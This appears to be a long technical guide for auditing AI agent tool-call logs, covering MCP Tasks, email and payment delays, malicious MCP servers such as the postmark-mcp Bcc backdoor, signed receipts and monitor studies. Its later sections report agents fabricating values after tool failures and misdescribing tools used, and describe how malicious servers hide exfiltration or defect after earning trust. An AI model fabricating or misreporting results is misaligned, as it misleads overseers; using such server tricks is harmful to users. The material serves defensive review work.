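| Effect visible to others | Customers can find the notices in their mailboxes | Visitors see the new version |

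The work can fail after any of the first three moments, so the reviewer needs to know which one a response marks before looking for evidence of the later ones.

### What acceptance promises

RFC 9110, the standard that defines HTTP status codes, uses 202 to mean that the server has accepted a request but hasn't finished processing it. The server may never carry out the request, because a later step may disallow it. HTTP has no way to send a second status when the work ends, so the server ought to describe the request's current state and point to a place where the client can check again. If a logged response contains such a link or a job number, the reviewer should look for a later call that used it.

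The 202 often doesn't reach the agent's log. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a server uses 202 only for one-way notifications and answers a tool call with data or a stream of messages, normally with a 200. When the mail provider returns 202 to the tool server, the log shows that status only if the tool's programmer copied it into the tool's response. Some services also return 200 as soon as they have queued the work, so a 200 doesn't prove that the work is complete.

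An emailed notice has to be accepted at least twice, first by the provider when the tool submits it and then by the customer's mail server, which may refuse it. Under RFC 5321, the standard for transferring email, a server that accepts a message becomes responsible for delivering it or reporting the failure. That report, called a bounce, goes to the message's return address, so the agent's log won't contain it unless the agent reads that mailbox or asks the provider for delivery events.

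Suppose the provider accepted all 500 notices on Tuesday evening. "Accepted" was true for all of them, but by Wednesday morning customers' mail servers have taken 481, permanently refused 12 because the addresses no longer exist, and temporarily refused the other 7. Those 7 may stay unsettled for days, because RFC 5321 advises senders to keep trying for at least four to five days. The 481 are still one step short of the last moment in the table, because mail providers usually record a message as "delivered" when the receiving server takes it, and that server can still put it in a spam folder.

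In *Why Our AI Agent Kept Lying to Us*, Alex Wu describes a small company's agent that emailed potential customers. The mail service returned 200 OK for each message, and the agent logged "email sent" each time. The sender's address was misconfigured in a way that the service accepted but a later mail server rejected. The company got no replies for four days before it found the fault.

It then began counting this task as successful only if the contact's record showed the message and the mail service showed a delivered event. A check 30 minutes after each action found three more silent failures in two weeks, including a webhook (a message that one service sends another when something happens) whose receiver returned 200 without processing it. Tasks that had needed two tool calls now needed four to six.

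The sample code in Wu's post is weaker than the new rule. It checks only for an `email-sent` tag in the customer database, which an agent could have added after a false report of success. It also retries if the check fails, and a retry after 30 minutes could send the customer two copies if the provider is still trying to deliver the first.

### How MCP handles long-running work

Some tools take longer to finish than a harness will keep a connection open. Developers used to split such a tool into separate tools for starting the job, checking it and collecting the result, and relied on the agent to call them all. *Tasks* (Bansal and Chang, 2025), which proposed MCP's first standard method for handling them, describes research agents that checked once and then ended their turn, claiming to be "waiting". They couldn't resume until the user wrote again. A log from such a session can end with a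 job number and no result.

In the current version of MCP, long-running work is an optional extension that the harness and the server must both support. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the extension's specification, sets out the exchange:

1. The harness includes in its request a statement that it supports tasks. The server decides whether to return the result directly or create a task.
2. If it creates one, it returns a handle. This has the `resultType` "task", an identifier, a status, a suggested interval between checks, and a lifetime. The server must store the task before it returns the handle.
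3. The harness polls, which means that it repeatedly calls `tasks/get` with the identifier.
4. If the server needs an approval or other input, the reply to a poll contains the question. The harness sends the answer with `tasks/update`.
5. When the work ends, the reply to the next poll contains the tool's result or an error.
6. When the lifetime runs out, the server may delete the task and its result. The lifetime starts at the task's creation, so it can end before the work does.

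A task has one of five statuses:

| Status | Meaning | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| `working` | The server is processing the request | Which step it has reached |
| `input_required` | The server is waiting for input | Whether anyone has seen the question |
| `completed` | The tool returned a result | Whether the result reports an error |
| `failed` | A protocol error ended the call | What the tool changed first |
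| `cancelled` | The server marked the task as cancelled | What the tool changed, and whether it has stopped |

The last three statuses are final. `working` can cover very different stages. Davis (2026), a technologist at Temporal, which makes software for long-running processes, uses an invoice as an example in the talk *MCP Tasks (async)*. Validating the invoice, reconciling it with the accounts and paying it all appear as `working`. A manager's approval takes the task out of `input_required`, but the payment comes later.

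*Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) includes real messages from a task that wrote a report. The server created the task at 15:11:40 and recorded its completion 30 seconds later. It suggested polling once per second and gave the task a lifetime of five minutes. A reviewer who asked the server about the task the next morning could have received only "Task not found", so the log needs to contain the last reply.

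### Four ways to misread a task

The word "complete" can appear in a log before the task has finished. Every successful reply to a poll must have the `resultType` "complete", which means only that the server has answered the poll. At one poll per second, a log of Vaswani's task could contain about 30 such replies before the report existed. Two examples in the specification also break this rule by putting "task" in that field. Searching for the `status` field is therefore safer than relying on `resultType`.

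The status `completed` also includes tool calls that returned `isError: true`. If the billing agent's price update had run as a task while the pricing service was down, the last reply could look like this, leaving out its timestamps:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 14,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete",
            "taskId": "786512e2-9e0d-44bd-8f29-789f320fe840",
            "status": "completed",
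            "result": {"content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Pricing service unavailable"}],
                       "isError": true}}}
```

The extension reserves `failed` for protocol errors, so a dashboard that counts failed tasks would miss this one. A `failed` task may still have changed something. The guide to MCP's C# library, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, gives the example of an unhandled exception in a server's custom code, which could occur after half the prices have changed. A server may also mark a task as failed when the task's lifetime runs out.

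A third problem is that the server must acknowledge a `tasks/cancel` request but doesn't have to stop the work. The acknowledgement can arrive while the status is still `working`, and the task may go on to finish normally. Replies to `tasks/update` can also arrive before the status changes. Because the harness doesn't need to poll again after cancelling, the log may end at the acknowledgement. If the agent spots a mistake in the notices and cancels the job, the reviewer still has to find out how many were sent.

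Even after a task's status becomes `cancelled`, its tool may still be running. With its standard task storage, the C# library marks the task as cancelled before it signals the tool to stop. A tool that ignores the signal could send all 500 notices, and the status would remain `cancelled` because a final status can't change.

The fourth misreading comes from software that hides the task. The C# library can poll the server itself and return only the final result, so a log of tool results may show one slow call. If a task stays in `input_required` for 60 polls without a new question, the library stops polling, asks the server to cancel the task, and raises an exception. The harness then logs an error for a task that may still exist. Model Context Protocol explains that under the 2025 version, a server could supply a placeholder response for the model to read while the task ran. A transcript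 from that period may therefore contain a tool response written before the tool had finished.

### Changes since the June draft

The rules a log reader needs have changed little since the June 2026 draft. In November, the project's overview, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, still listed the same five statuses and described cancellation as "not always honored". The July release renumbered some errors, though. According to Model Context Protocol, a harness that sends a request without declaring the support that request needs now gets error -32021 instead of -32003, so a search across old and new logs has to include both codes.

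*Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), an analysis by the security company Mindgard, found that the accepted proposal required servers to check whether a client had permission to access a task, but the extension's published specification did not. If a task is `cancelled` but the harness log contains no cancellation request, another client with the task's identifier may have sent one. Mindgard thinks the omission was accidental and reported it to the maintainers.

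The details could change again. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a roadmap updated on 16 November, the next release is targeted for 30 March 2027, and tasks are expected to join the core protocol eventually.

### When the handle gets lost

A task helps the harness recover from a broken connection only if the harness has the task's identifier. If the connection breaks while the server is returning the identifier, the task may be running, but the harness can't check on it. The 2025 version let a client list its tasks. Model Context Protocol explains that the designers removed this feature because many servers couldn't determine which tasks belonged to which caller.

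Bansal and Chang proposed that the client choose the identifier, which could then serve as an idempotency key. They warned that if the server chose it, as it does in the current extension, a client that got no response would have no safe way to retry.

The July release adds to the risk because the harness can't resume a broken response stream and must send the request again under a new number. The server is supposed to treat a closed stream as a cancellation of the original request, but it may already have made changes, and tasks have their own cancellation method. The second request can therefore repeat the work, with the same risk of duplicates as any retry after a timeout. The log would show two calls with identical arguments and only one task identifier, so the reviewer could find out what the first call did only by checking the target.

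A harness can also lose a handle it has already received, for instance if it crashes. The extension recommends storing identifiers durably, and Davis argues that it should require this.

### A correct change that looks missing

Many systems keep several copies of their data. A change reaches one copy first and the others later, so for a short time a read can return the old value. Engineers call such a system eventually consistent if all the copies will agree once changes stop.

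Suppose that an agent asks for a $5 price rise for a customer who pays $40, then checks the result in a copy that lags by about a second:

| Seconds | Event | Main copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The server raises the price and returns "success" | $45 | $40 |
| 0.4 | The agent reads the second copy and finds $40 | $45 | $40 |
| 0.5 | The agent concludes that the change failed and asks for it again | $50 | $40 |
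| 1.1 | The first rise reaches the second copy | $50 | $45 |
| 1.5 | The second rise reaches the second copy | $50 | $50 |

The tool response was correct, but the agent's check wrongly indicated a problem, which led to an overcharge. A check between 1.1 and 1.5 seconds would have found the intended $45, even though the main copy already had $50. Repeating the request would have done no harm if the agent had asked the server to set the price to $45.

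How soon a change becomes visible can depend on how the agent reads the data. In Elasticsearch, requesting a document by its identifier normally returns the latest version at once, but a search finds new documents only after a refresh, which by default happens about once a second for an index in regular use. An agent that adds a record and immediately searches for it may therefore find nothing. In DynamoDB, ordinary reads may be slightly out of date, but the caller can request a table read that reflects every completed write. When a logged check found nothing, the reviewer should note how soon after the write it ran and which copy or index it read.

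The Tasks extension avoids this problem for new tasks, since a server must not return a handle until a poll for that task would find it. A "Task not found" error a second after creation therefore points to a server fault, such as separate machines that don't share their records. The same error a day later may mean only that the task has expired.

### Effects that begin after the response

A tool can finish its own work when other work it set off has barely begun. A database trigger, which is code that runs when a row changes, usually runs as part of the change itself, but it may queue a job for later. Webhooks can arrive late or fail at the receiving end. Scheduled jobs take longer still. If the company issues invoices on the first of the month, nobody can confirm on the 10th that the 500 new prices produce correct invoices.

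Deployments often fail after the request has been accepted. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, accepts a new version by storing the request, but the machines may then be unable to download or start that version. According to the Kubernetes documentation, by default the system reports a stalled rollout after 10 minutes without progress. An agent that stops at the first response would report a successful deployment up to 10 minutes before the platform reported a problem. The old version usually keeps running in the meantime, so a test must check which version responded, not just that the website responds.

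Stripe tells businesses that a card refund appears as a credit about 5 to 10 business days after they issue it, depending on the customer's bank. A refund can also fail after Stripe has accepted it, for example because the customer has closed the account. The provider's ledger can show the next morning whether the company issued the $2,000 refund, but the customer may not have the money yet.

### Setting a waiting period

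A missing effect becomes better evidence of failure as time passes, and the waiting period should reflect how quickly that happens. Let p be the probability, before any check, that the action worked or will work. Let F(t) be the share of successful actions whose effects are visible by time t. If nothing is visible at t, the probability that the effect is still on its way is

p(1 − F(t)) / (p(1 − F(t)) + 1 − p)

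If 95% of actions succeed, the results are:

| Share of effects normally visible by now | Chance that a missing effect is still on its way |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 99% | 16% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

A 16% chance may be low enough to justify repeating a harmless change, such as setting a label, but it is too high for a refund, which needs an idempotency key or a definite answer from the provider.

A team can measure the delay by making harmless test changes and timing how long each takes to become visible. If 299 independent tests all become visible within two seconds, the team can be 95% confident that at least 99% of changes will appear that quickly. Reaching the same confidence for 99.9% takes 2,995 tests. The tests should run at busy times too, because queues and copies of the data tend to lag most then. For email and payments, using the provider's published limits is more practical than running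 tests.

The following periods are starting points, to replace with measurements or the service's own limits:

| Tool | When to check | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Database write | At once on the main copy, or after the longest measured lag on another | The new value |
| Email | After an hour, then daily for five days | A delivery or bounce for each address |
| Deployment | After the usual rollout time, then just after the platform's deadline | The version that is running |
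| Card refund | The next day, then after 10 business days | The provider's ledger, then the customer's statement |
| Scheduled job | After its next run | The job's output |
| MCP task | At the suggested interval, until the status is final | The tool's result, then the target |

The harness has to collect an MCP task's result before the task's lifetime ends. The server can change that lifetime while the task runs, so the harness should use the value in the server's most recent reply.

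Until the waiting period ends, the reviewer should record the outcome as pending. A useful entry identifies the action, the last moment that evidence supports, and the time of the next check. It also needs a final date, or it may stay pending forever. For the notices, it could read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Call 3, 500 price notices |
| Accepted | 500, Tuesday 18:04 |
| Taken by customers' mail servers | 481 |
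| Bounced | 12 |
| Pending | 7 |
| Last check | Wednesday 09:10 |
| Next check | Thursday 09:00 |
| Final check | Monday 09:00 |
| Evidence needed | A delivery or bounce event for each of the 7 |

The company can correct the 12 bad addresses now. It should not resend the notice to the other 7 while the provider is still trying to deliver it, because those recipients could get it twice. If the provider still has no final event for an address on Monday, the reviewer should change that entry from "pending" to "unknown". The reviewer should use "failed" only with evidence, such as a bounce or the provider's confirmation that it has stopped trying.

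## Allow for a compromised or dishonest tool server

The checks so far assume that a tool server's mistakes are accidental. A server can also return deliberately false responses because its author designed it to, its operator has something to hide, or an attacker has taken it over.

Accidental faults occur regardless of what the reviewer plans to check. A bad connection is as likely to lose a small refund as a large one, but someone who controls the server can falsify the response to the $2,000 refund and report the $5 refunds accurately. They can also run an honest service for months beforehand, so a clean history is weak evidence that later responses are true. If the reviewer asks the same server to confirm a change, it can return a second false response that matches the first.

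### Independence of evidence

Two pieces of evidence about a change are independent if an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely. Let A mean that the tool response is wrong, and B that the confirmation is wrong in the same way. Then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

If a tool's response and its confirmation each have a 2% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.04% of the time, or once in 2,500 cases. But if the confirmation comes from a server that always backs up its own false responses, it is wrong whenever the response is. The chance that both are wrong then stays at 2%, so the confirmation adds nothing.

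For one of the billing job's emails, the reviewer might have three pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Route to the reviewer | Can a dishonest tool server falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| The reply to the send call | Tool server | Yes |
| A later call asking whether the email arrived | Mail provider, then the same tool server | Yes, on the way through |
| The mail provider's own log, which the reviewer opens with a separate login | Mail provider | Only by deceiving or breaking into the provider |

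The email company Postmark's MCP server includes a tool of the kind in the second row, `diagnoseDelivery`. It looks up a recipient's recent messages, bounces and blocks in one call and returns a summary with a recommended action. This is a useful check if the server is genuine, but a counterfeit server could make up the whole summary. The summary isn't an independent record, because the provider's data passes through the program that the reviewer is judging.

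A provider's log is also not independent if the tool server's account can edit or delete its entries, because whoever controls the server can then change the log to match a false response.

A server's description of its own tools needs the same caution. Postmark labels each of its 24 tools with hints about whether the tool only reads data, can destroy data, or is safe to repeat. MCP requires clients to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A reviewer who skips every call to a "read-only" tool is relying on the server's author to have labelled it honestly.

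### The postmark-mcp package

The first known case of a malicious MCP server in real use came in September 2025. A developer published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. The package was a copy of Postmark's own MCP server, which had the same name and was on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

The security company Koi, which discovered the problem, reports that 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 had one extra line, which added an outside address to the blind-copy (Bcc) field of every email. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September. The server still sent each email to the right person and returned a success response. The copies sent to the outside address might contain invoices or password resets.

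Postmark said it was not involved with the package, had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident, and had found its own API unaffected. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs, and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

Koi's researchers found the copying by reading the code after their software flagged a change in the package's behaviour between versions. Nobody found it by reading tool responses. After Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm, but that didn't remove it from machines where people had installed it.

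It is uncertain how many emails went to the outsider. Koi, which sells software that blocks such packages, estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and assumed that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, so the 15 clean versions covered only about two days, although Koi's report describes the tool as having become part of developers' daily work. OSV published a public warning, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September.

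### What a gateway log would have shown

A gateway would probably have recorded nothing unusual. Postmark's *Teaching AI to speak email with our new MCP server* shows the genuine server's format at the time. The request contains a recipient, subject, text and tag. The reply confirms that the email was sent and gives the message ID, recipient and subject. Neither has a Bcc field. According to Koi, the extra line was the only change in version 1.0.16, so the copy's requests and replies should have looked the same.

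The tool server added the outside address later, when it wrote its own request to Postmark's API. A gateway sits between the harness and the tool server, so it never receives that request. If the harness connected directly to a copy of the package on the developer's own machine, the gateway would have had no record. Monitoring the machine's network connections would have revealed little, because the tool server connected to Postmark, as expected, and Postmark delivered the extra copy.

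A reviewer could still use the message ID in the reply to find Postmark's record of the message, which has separate fields for Cc, Bcc and recipients and would show the extra address. For the billing job's 500 notices, the To, Cc and Bcc fields should contain 500 addresses in total. If someone had secretly added a Bcc address to every notice, there would be 1,000. The customers couldn't have reported the extra address, since mail systems normally hide Bcc addresses from recipients.

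Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, a study of defences against malicious tool servers, use notation that fits this case. They write a tool call as

⟨d, x, y, τ⟩

where d is the tool's description, x the arguments, y the visible return and τ everything the server actually did. The client receives y. By default, τ stays on the server's side. With postmark-mcp, y was true, because the email did go to the person named in x, but τ also included a copy to someone else.

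When the server may be dishonest, the reviewer should write a postcondition that covers unrequested changes as well as the requested one. "The customer received the notice" would have been true for every email that the malicious version delivered, even though each email also went to someone else. A better postcondition is "The notice went to the customer and to nobody else," which would have been false for those emails.

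### Servers that change after earning trust

Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for a server that behaves well until people rely on it and then turns harmful. In the postmark-mcp case, the harmful change came with a new version. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, note that some configurations tell the harness to fetch the latest version of a server every time it starts, so a company can end up running different code from the code it inspected and approved.

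An honest owner may still lose control of a server. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six public registries and looked for ways an outsider could take one over. Some owners had published configuration examples that contained their own access tokens. Some registry entries pointed to account names that the owner had given up and someone else could claim. After either kind of takeover, the server's listing, name and good reputation would stay the same.

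A server's behavior can also change without a new version if its code contains a condition for when to start misbehaving. Zhou and colleagues describe servers that appear harmless in early interactions and cause harm in later ones. Suppose a refund tool pays the first ten customers correctly and sends the eleventh refund to someone else. After ten calls, its log and the payment provider's ledger are the same as they would be with an honest tool.

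A short calculation shows how little a clean history then proves. Let m be the probability, before any calls, that the server is dishonest, and let q be the probability that a dishonest server would pass n checks in a row. After n clean checks, the probability that the server is dishonest is

mq / (mq + 1 − m)

Suppose the prior probability that the server is dishonest, m, is 1%, and the reviewer has checked 1,000 calls against the target and found no problem. If a dishonest server would misreport a random 1% of calls, the probability that it would pass every check, q, is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, and the probability of dishonesty falls below one in a million. If it would report every call correctly until a valuable one came along, q is 1 and the probability of dishonesty is still 1%.

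The reviewer can at least check that the history belongs to the same program. For a server on the company's own machines, this means recording the version and a checksum of the code on the day of each session. The operator of a remote server can replace the code without telling anyone, and the version number is only what the operator reports.

The reviewer also cannot assume that somebody else has screened the server. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) compares published attacks on MCP systems with the available defences. Most defences focus on individual tools, leaving gaps in the protection of the harness, the network connection, and the registries where people get servers.

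### Experiments with malicious servers

Zhao and colleagues built twelve malicious test servers, one for each kind of attack in their classification. They tested each server 15 times in each of ten combinations of three applications and five models from 2024 and 2025. A tool with hidden extra code succeeded in all 150 runs. The applications couldn't check whether a tool did only what its description said, and the tool's response didn't mention the extra action.

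The 100% figure comes from one server that the researchers wrote to succeed, so it doesn't measure how often malicious servers succeed in general. It does show that nothing in those applications would have stopped such a tool. A more capable model would have had the same difficulty, because the text it received didn't contain the evidence.

The team then generated 120 malicious servers, ten of each kind, and ran two security scanners on them. One scanner, mcp-scan, mainly checks tool descriptions and flagged only four of the 120. The other, AI-Infra-Guard, has a language model read the source code. It caught seven of the ten servers with hidden code in a tool but only two of the ten whose tools returned manipulative output. The 120 servers were built from a small stock of shared malicious parts, so they are less varied than 120 independently written servers would be. Even so, the scanner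 that read the source code did much better than the one that mainly read tool descriptions.

Zhou and colleagues tested 76 malicious servers with six models. Without a defence, the agents resisted 10.05% of the attacks on average. The researchers then added a defence with three parts:

- Before real use, it sends the server harmless test calls and looks for behaviour that doesn't match the description.
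- During use, it runs the server in a restricted environment and records what the server does to files and the network.
- After a number of calls, it compares recent behaviour with earlier behaviour.

With all three parts, the average rose to 95.30%. The results for the 16 servers that changed later are the most relevant to a reviewer, and undefended agents stopped none of these servers. Test calls alone caught between 2% and 55%, depending on the model, so a trial run before approval missed many of them. Recording the server's actual effects caught another 35% to 58%, the largest share of detections for most models, and comparing behaviour over time added 1% to 27%.

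That kind of monitoring is usually possible only when a company runs the server itself. The defence also wrongly flagged 29% of harmless servers with one model, 19% with another and about 2% with the best model, although the paper's abstract describes it as avoiding false alarms.

Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, judged attacks by the final state of a test system and a complete trace of calls. They didn't rely on the agent's account because agents sometimes omitted or misdescribed the tools they had used. Across 2,579 runs with four models, 31.9% of attacks succeeded, and the rate for malicious servers was 34.5%. This is far below the 100% that Zhao and colleagues found for hidden code, probably because the two studies measured different things. Many of Hao and Tan's attacks depended on persuading the agent to take a further harmful step, which leaves a call in the log. Hidden code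 works without that step, so no such call appears.

### What a signature proves

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would add signed receipts to logs to make them more trustworthy. A digital signature is a value that software computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. If someone later changes "$2,000" to "$200" in the message, the check fails.

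A tamper-evident log protects the sequence as well as the entries. In the simplest design, each entry comes with a hash, a checksum that is extremely hard to forge, computed from the entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Editing or removing the fourth entry changes h₄ and every hash after it, so anyone who kept a later hash can detect the change. If no outsider kept one, the person who runs the log can edit an entry and recompute the hashes. Stronger designs therefore publish the hashes or have independent witnesses sign them.

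A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. If a tool server returns "refunded" without paying the customer, and a gateway signs that response, the signature will pass every check even though the logged response is false.

What a receipt is worth to the reviewer depends on who signs it:

| Signer | What a valid receipt establishes | What it leaves open |
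|---|---|---|
| The software that runs the agent | The model didn't invent the call | Whether the response was true |
| A relay between harness and tool server | Which request and response passed through | What the server did with the request |
| The tool server | The server returned this response | Whether the response was true |
| The final recipient, such as a mail provider | What the provider says it received and did | Errors by the provider, and anything that happened later |

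Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) has the agent's own software sign a receipt for each tool call, with hashes of the input and output. The model doesn't have the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call it made up. This is a good defence against an agent that invents a refund, but it doesn't detect a false refund reported by the tool server, because the receipt contains a hash of whatever the server returned.

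Gupta's *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) makes the broader claim, for a similar design, that an agent can't perform an operation undetected because every valid tool call passes through the layer that signs receipts. This is true only of actions the layer can observe, which excludes whatever a script does after the agent starts it.

Other designs put the signature in a relay. In *Every MCP Tool Call My AI Makes Now Gets a Signed Receipt*, Jongerius argues that an agent's account of its work is a claim, not evidence, and places a signing relay between the MCP client and the server. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) records the arguments, a hash of the output and an outcome flag for each call, but does not sign the model's prose or untrusted text from a tool. This helps readers distinguish the record of a call from what the agent or the tool wrote about it, but the relay cannot check the database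 or mailbox behind the tool server.

Some receipts prove less than a reader might expect. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines receipts for access decisions. Such a receipt could prove that a policy allowed the $2,000 refund, but not that anyone paid it. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) lets the agent and the party that delegated the work sign the same record. The draft states that two valid signatures don't show that the action was carried out correctly or rule out collusion between the signers. The record's `success` field means only that the call met the agent's own test for success.

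Commercial products offer less. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs blocks of Claude's reasoning so that its API can confirm where they came from, while AWS Bedrock keeps audit logs but doesn't sign individual calls. Neither feature helps show whether a tool server's response was true.

### Receipts from the final recipient

The best case for signed receipts comes from Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, who argues that the signer should be the service that receives the call. He compares it to a notary, who was present at the event but is separate from the person whose actions are on record. His protocol, Sello, works like this:

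1. The agent presents an authorization token, which contains a public key belonging to the agent's owner.
2. The service carries out or refuses the request.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with the service's own key, and publishes it in a public tamper-evident log.
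5. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

Whoever runs the agent can't forge or rewrite these receipts without the service's key. If a payment provider signs a receipt for a refund that the customer never gets, the company can prove what the provider stated. A provider with thousands of customers has much more to lose from a provable lie than the anonymous author of a free package. Where the receipts differ from the agent's log, the reviewer also knows which calls to investigate.

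Receipts require little processing time or storage. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt was 467 bytes. Figuera used a simulated log, so the times exclude sending receipts over a network.

For a reviewer, the most important choice is which service signs the receipt. Figuera counts MCP servers among the services that could sign, but a receipt from the malicious postmark-mcp server would have come from the dishonest party. A receipt from Postmark would have been independent of that server, but the standard fields contain only a hash of the input. Unless Postmark also listed the email's recipients in an optional field, the owner could detect the extra Bcc address only by reconstructing the request an honest server would have sent and finding that its hash was different.

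Figuera acknowledges other gaps. A service can collude with whoever runs the agent. An action that goes through a service outside the scheme produces no receipt, so a missing receipt proves little. The public log can return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten will pass every check. Proving that the set is complete takes further measures, such as downloading the whole log or using several logs with different operators.

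The largest gap is adoption, which Figuera put at zero among services in 2026. He saw no commercial reason for them to join, but suggests this could change if a law required such receipts or payment systems settled only transactions that had them. Until then, a reviewer who wants the final recipient's account has to open that recipient's own records.

### When more logged calls don't help

A response is evidence of a change only if the server would be less likely to return it had the change not been made. The ratio

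L = P(response | change made) / P(response | change not made)

measures its strength. If a server returns "success" in both cases, L is 1. When every response in a log has this defect, n of them together have a strength of 1ⁿ, which is still 1. A log of ten million successes is then no better than an empty one.

A log can't replace a state check, however many calls it contains, in these cases:

- Someone who controls the server could gain from falsifying this particular response, and nothing outside the server limits when they do it.
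- Every confirmation in the log came through the same server, including any reads that the agent made after the change.
- The harm would be an extra effect that the response has no field for, such as a hidden copy of an email.
- The server's code may have changed since the calls that somebody checked.
- The log is signed, but the only party with knowledge of the effect is the server under suspicion.

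Random spot checks of the target are as weak here as they were for the three unchanged prices. Comparing the provider's full ledger with the company's list of intended refunds would find even a single diverted refund, if the ledger shows where the money went.

For the billing job, the reviewer should open the payment provider's records with a login that the refund tool doesn't have, and check the amount and destination of every refund that day. For the notices, the reviewer should export every To, Cc and Bcc address from the mail provider and look for any that don't belong to one of the 500 customers.

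## Find out whether the agent would have noticed

After the price update returned "Success", the billing agent went straight on to email the customers. This is evidence that the response was accurate only if the agent would have reacted to a false one, for example by stopping, trying again or mentioning the problem. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether agents react to false responses.

### Thirty tasks with faulty tools

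Kaynar and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks involving real files, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted shell. They caused nine kinds of fault, including timeouts, locked databases, files the agent had no permission to read, and results with some data missing. Every task had another route to the answer. Four models made 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

The researchers compared each final answer with the known correct answer. They counted an answer as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable.

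| Model | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

Fabrication depended more on the kind of fault than on the model. When the system denied permission, 15.3% of runs ended in fabrication and 78.1% in honest failure. When the fault was partial data, 38.3% ended in fabrication. The rate is probably higher among agents that actually received partial data, because in about 100 of the 324 partial-data runs the agent never made the targeted call or the fault changed nothing.

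In a further test, the researchers kept the faulty call the same and varied only the tool's response. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after partial data, 19.8% after an empty result, and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable.

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts plausible data the first time it arrives and builds its answer on it. In 91% of the runs where a partial-data or malformed-data fault occurred, the agent repeated the call at most once. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7.0% of runs, but this doesn't show that repeating a call prevents fabrication. Those agents had an error message to react to, whereas repeating a partial-data call returned degraded data again.

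### What a monitor caught

The researchers then added a second, stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) as a monitor that could step in once an error had appeared. Code also checked the final answer, for example by looking for its numbers in the tool outputs. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. The monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps.

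The monitor helped much less on partial data, cutting fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. No error appeared in most of these runs, so the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324. The code also had few discrepancies to detect, because a total computed from half the rows agrees with the rows the agent received.

Telling the agent never to make up a value lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall but left it at 40% on partial data. An agent that believes its data is complete has no reason to think the instruction applies.

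### Marked and unmarked failures

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* studies what a model does after a bad tool response. Its benchmark has 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as what the balance of a particular account is. The model had to call a tool, and the tool always returned something unusable. Two of the eight failure types had the status "error", and the other six had "ok".

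The main analysis used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 688 questions that the tool was supposed to be able to answer. The researchers counted a reply as dishonest if the model stated a value that the tool hadn't supplied, or blamed an invented policy or limitation. Under a typical company prompt, 14.10% of replies were dishonest, with large differences between failure types:

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest replies |
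|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Required field missing | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |

Adding an instruction that required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering cut the overall rate to 0.87%. More than 99% of the replies marked FAILED were honest reports, so a reviewer whose agents use this line can search the log for FAILED. An OK is harder to interpret. Every tool response in the benchmark was unusable, and many were visibly so, so it is unclear how the line performs on good data or on a believable wrong number.

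Both studies found that agents were more honest about failures they could see. They differ on truncated data, which caused the most fabrication in the first study and the least among unmarked failures in the second. But the data was truncated differently. In the first study, by Kaynar and colleagues, agents still had some rows and could compute a total from them, whereas in the second the requested value was gone and nothing resembling an answer remained. The danger for a reviewer is truncation that leaves a usable-looking result.

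They also differ on marked failures. Gemini was never dishonest about a timeout under the company prompt, but agents in the first study fabricated in 14.7% of runs with a timeout. This may be partly because the first study's tasks had several steps and offered other data from which to build a wrong answer.

Most of these faults affected data that agents read, not changes they made. The researchers caused the faults deliberately, so the rates measure what happens after a fault, not how often faults occur. None of the models was among the strongest available in December 2026.

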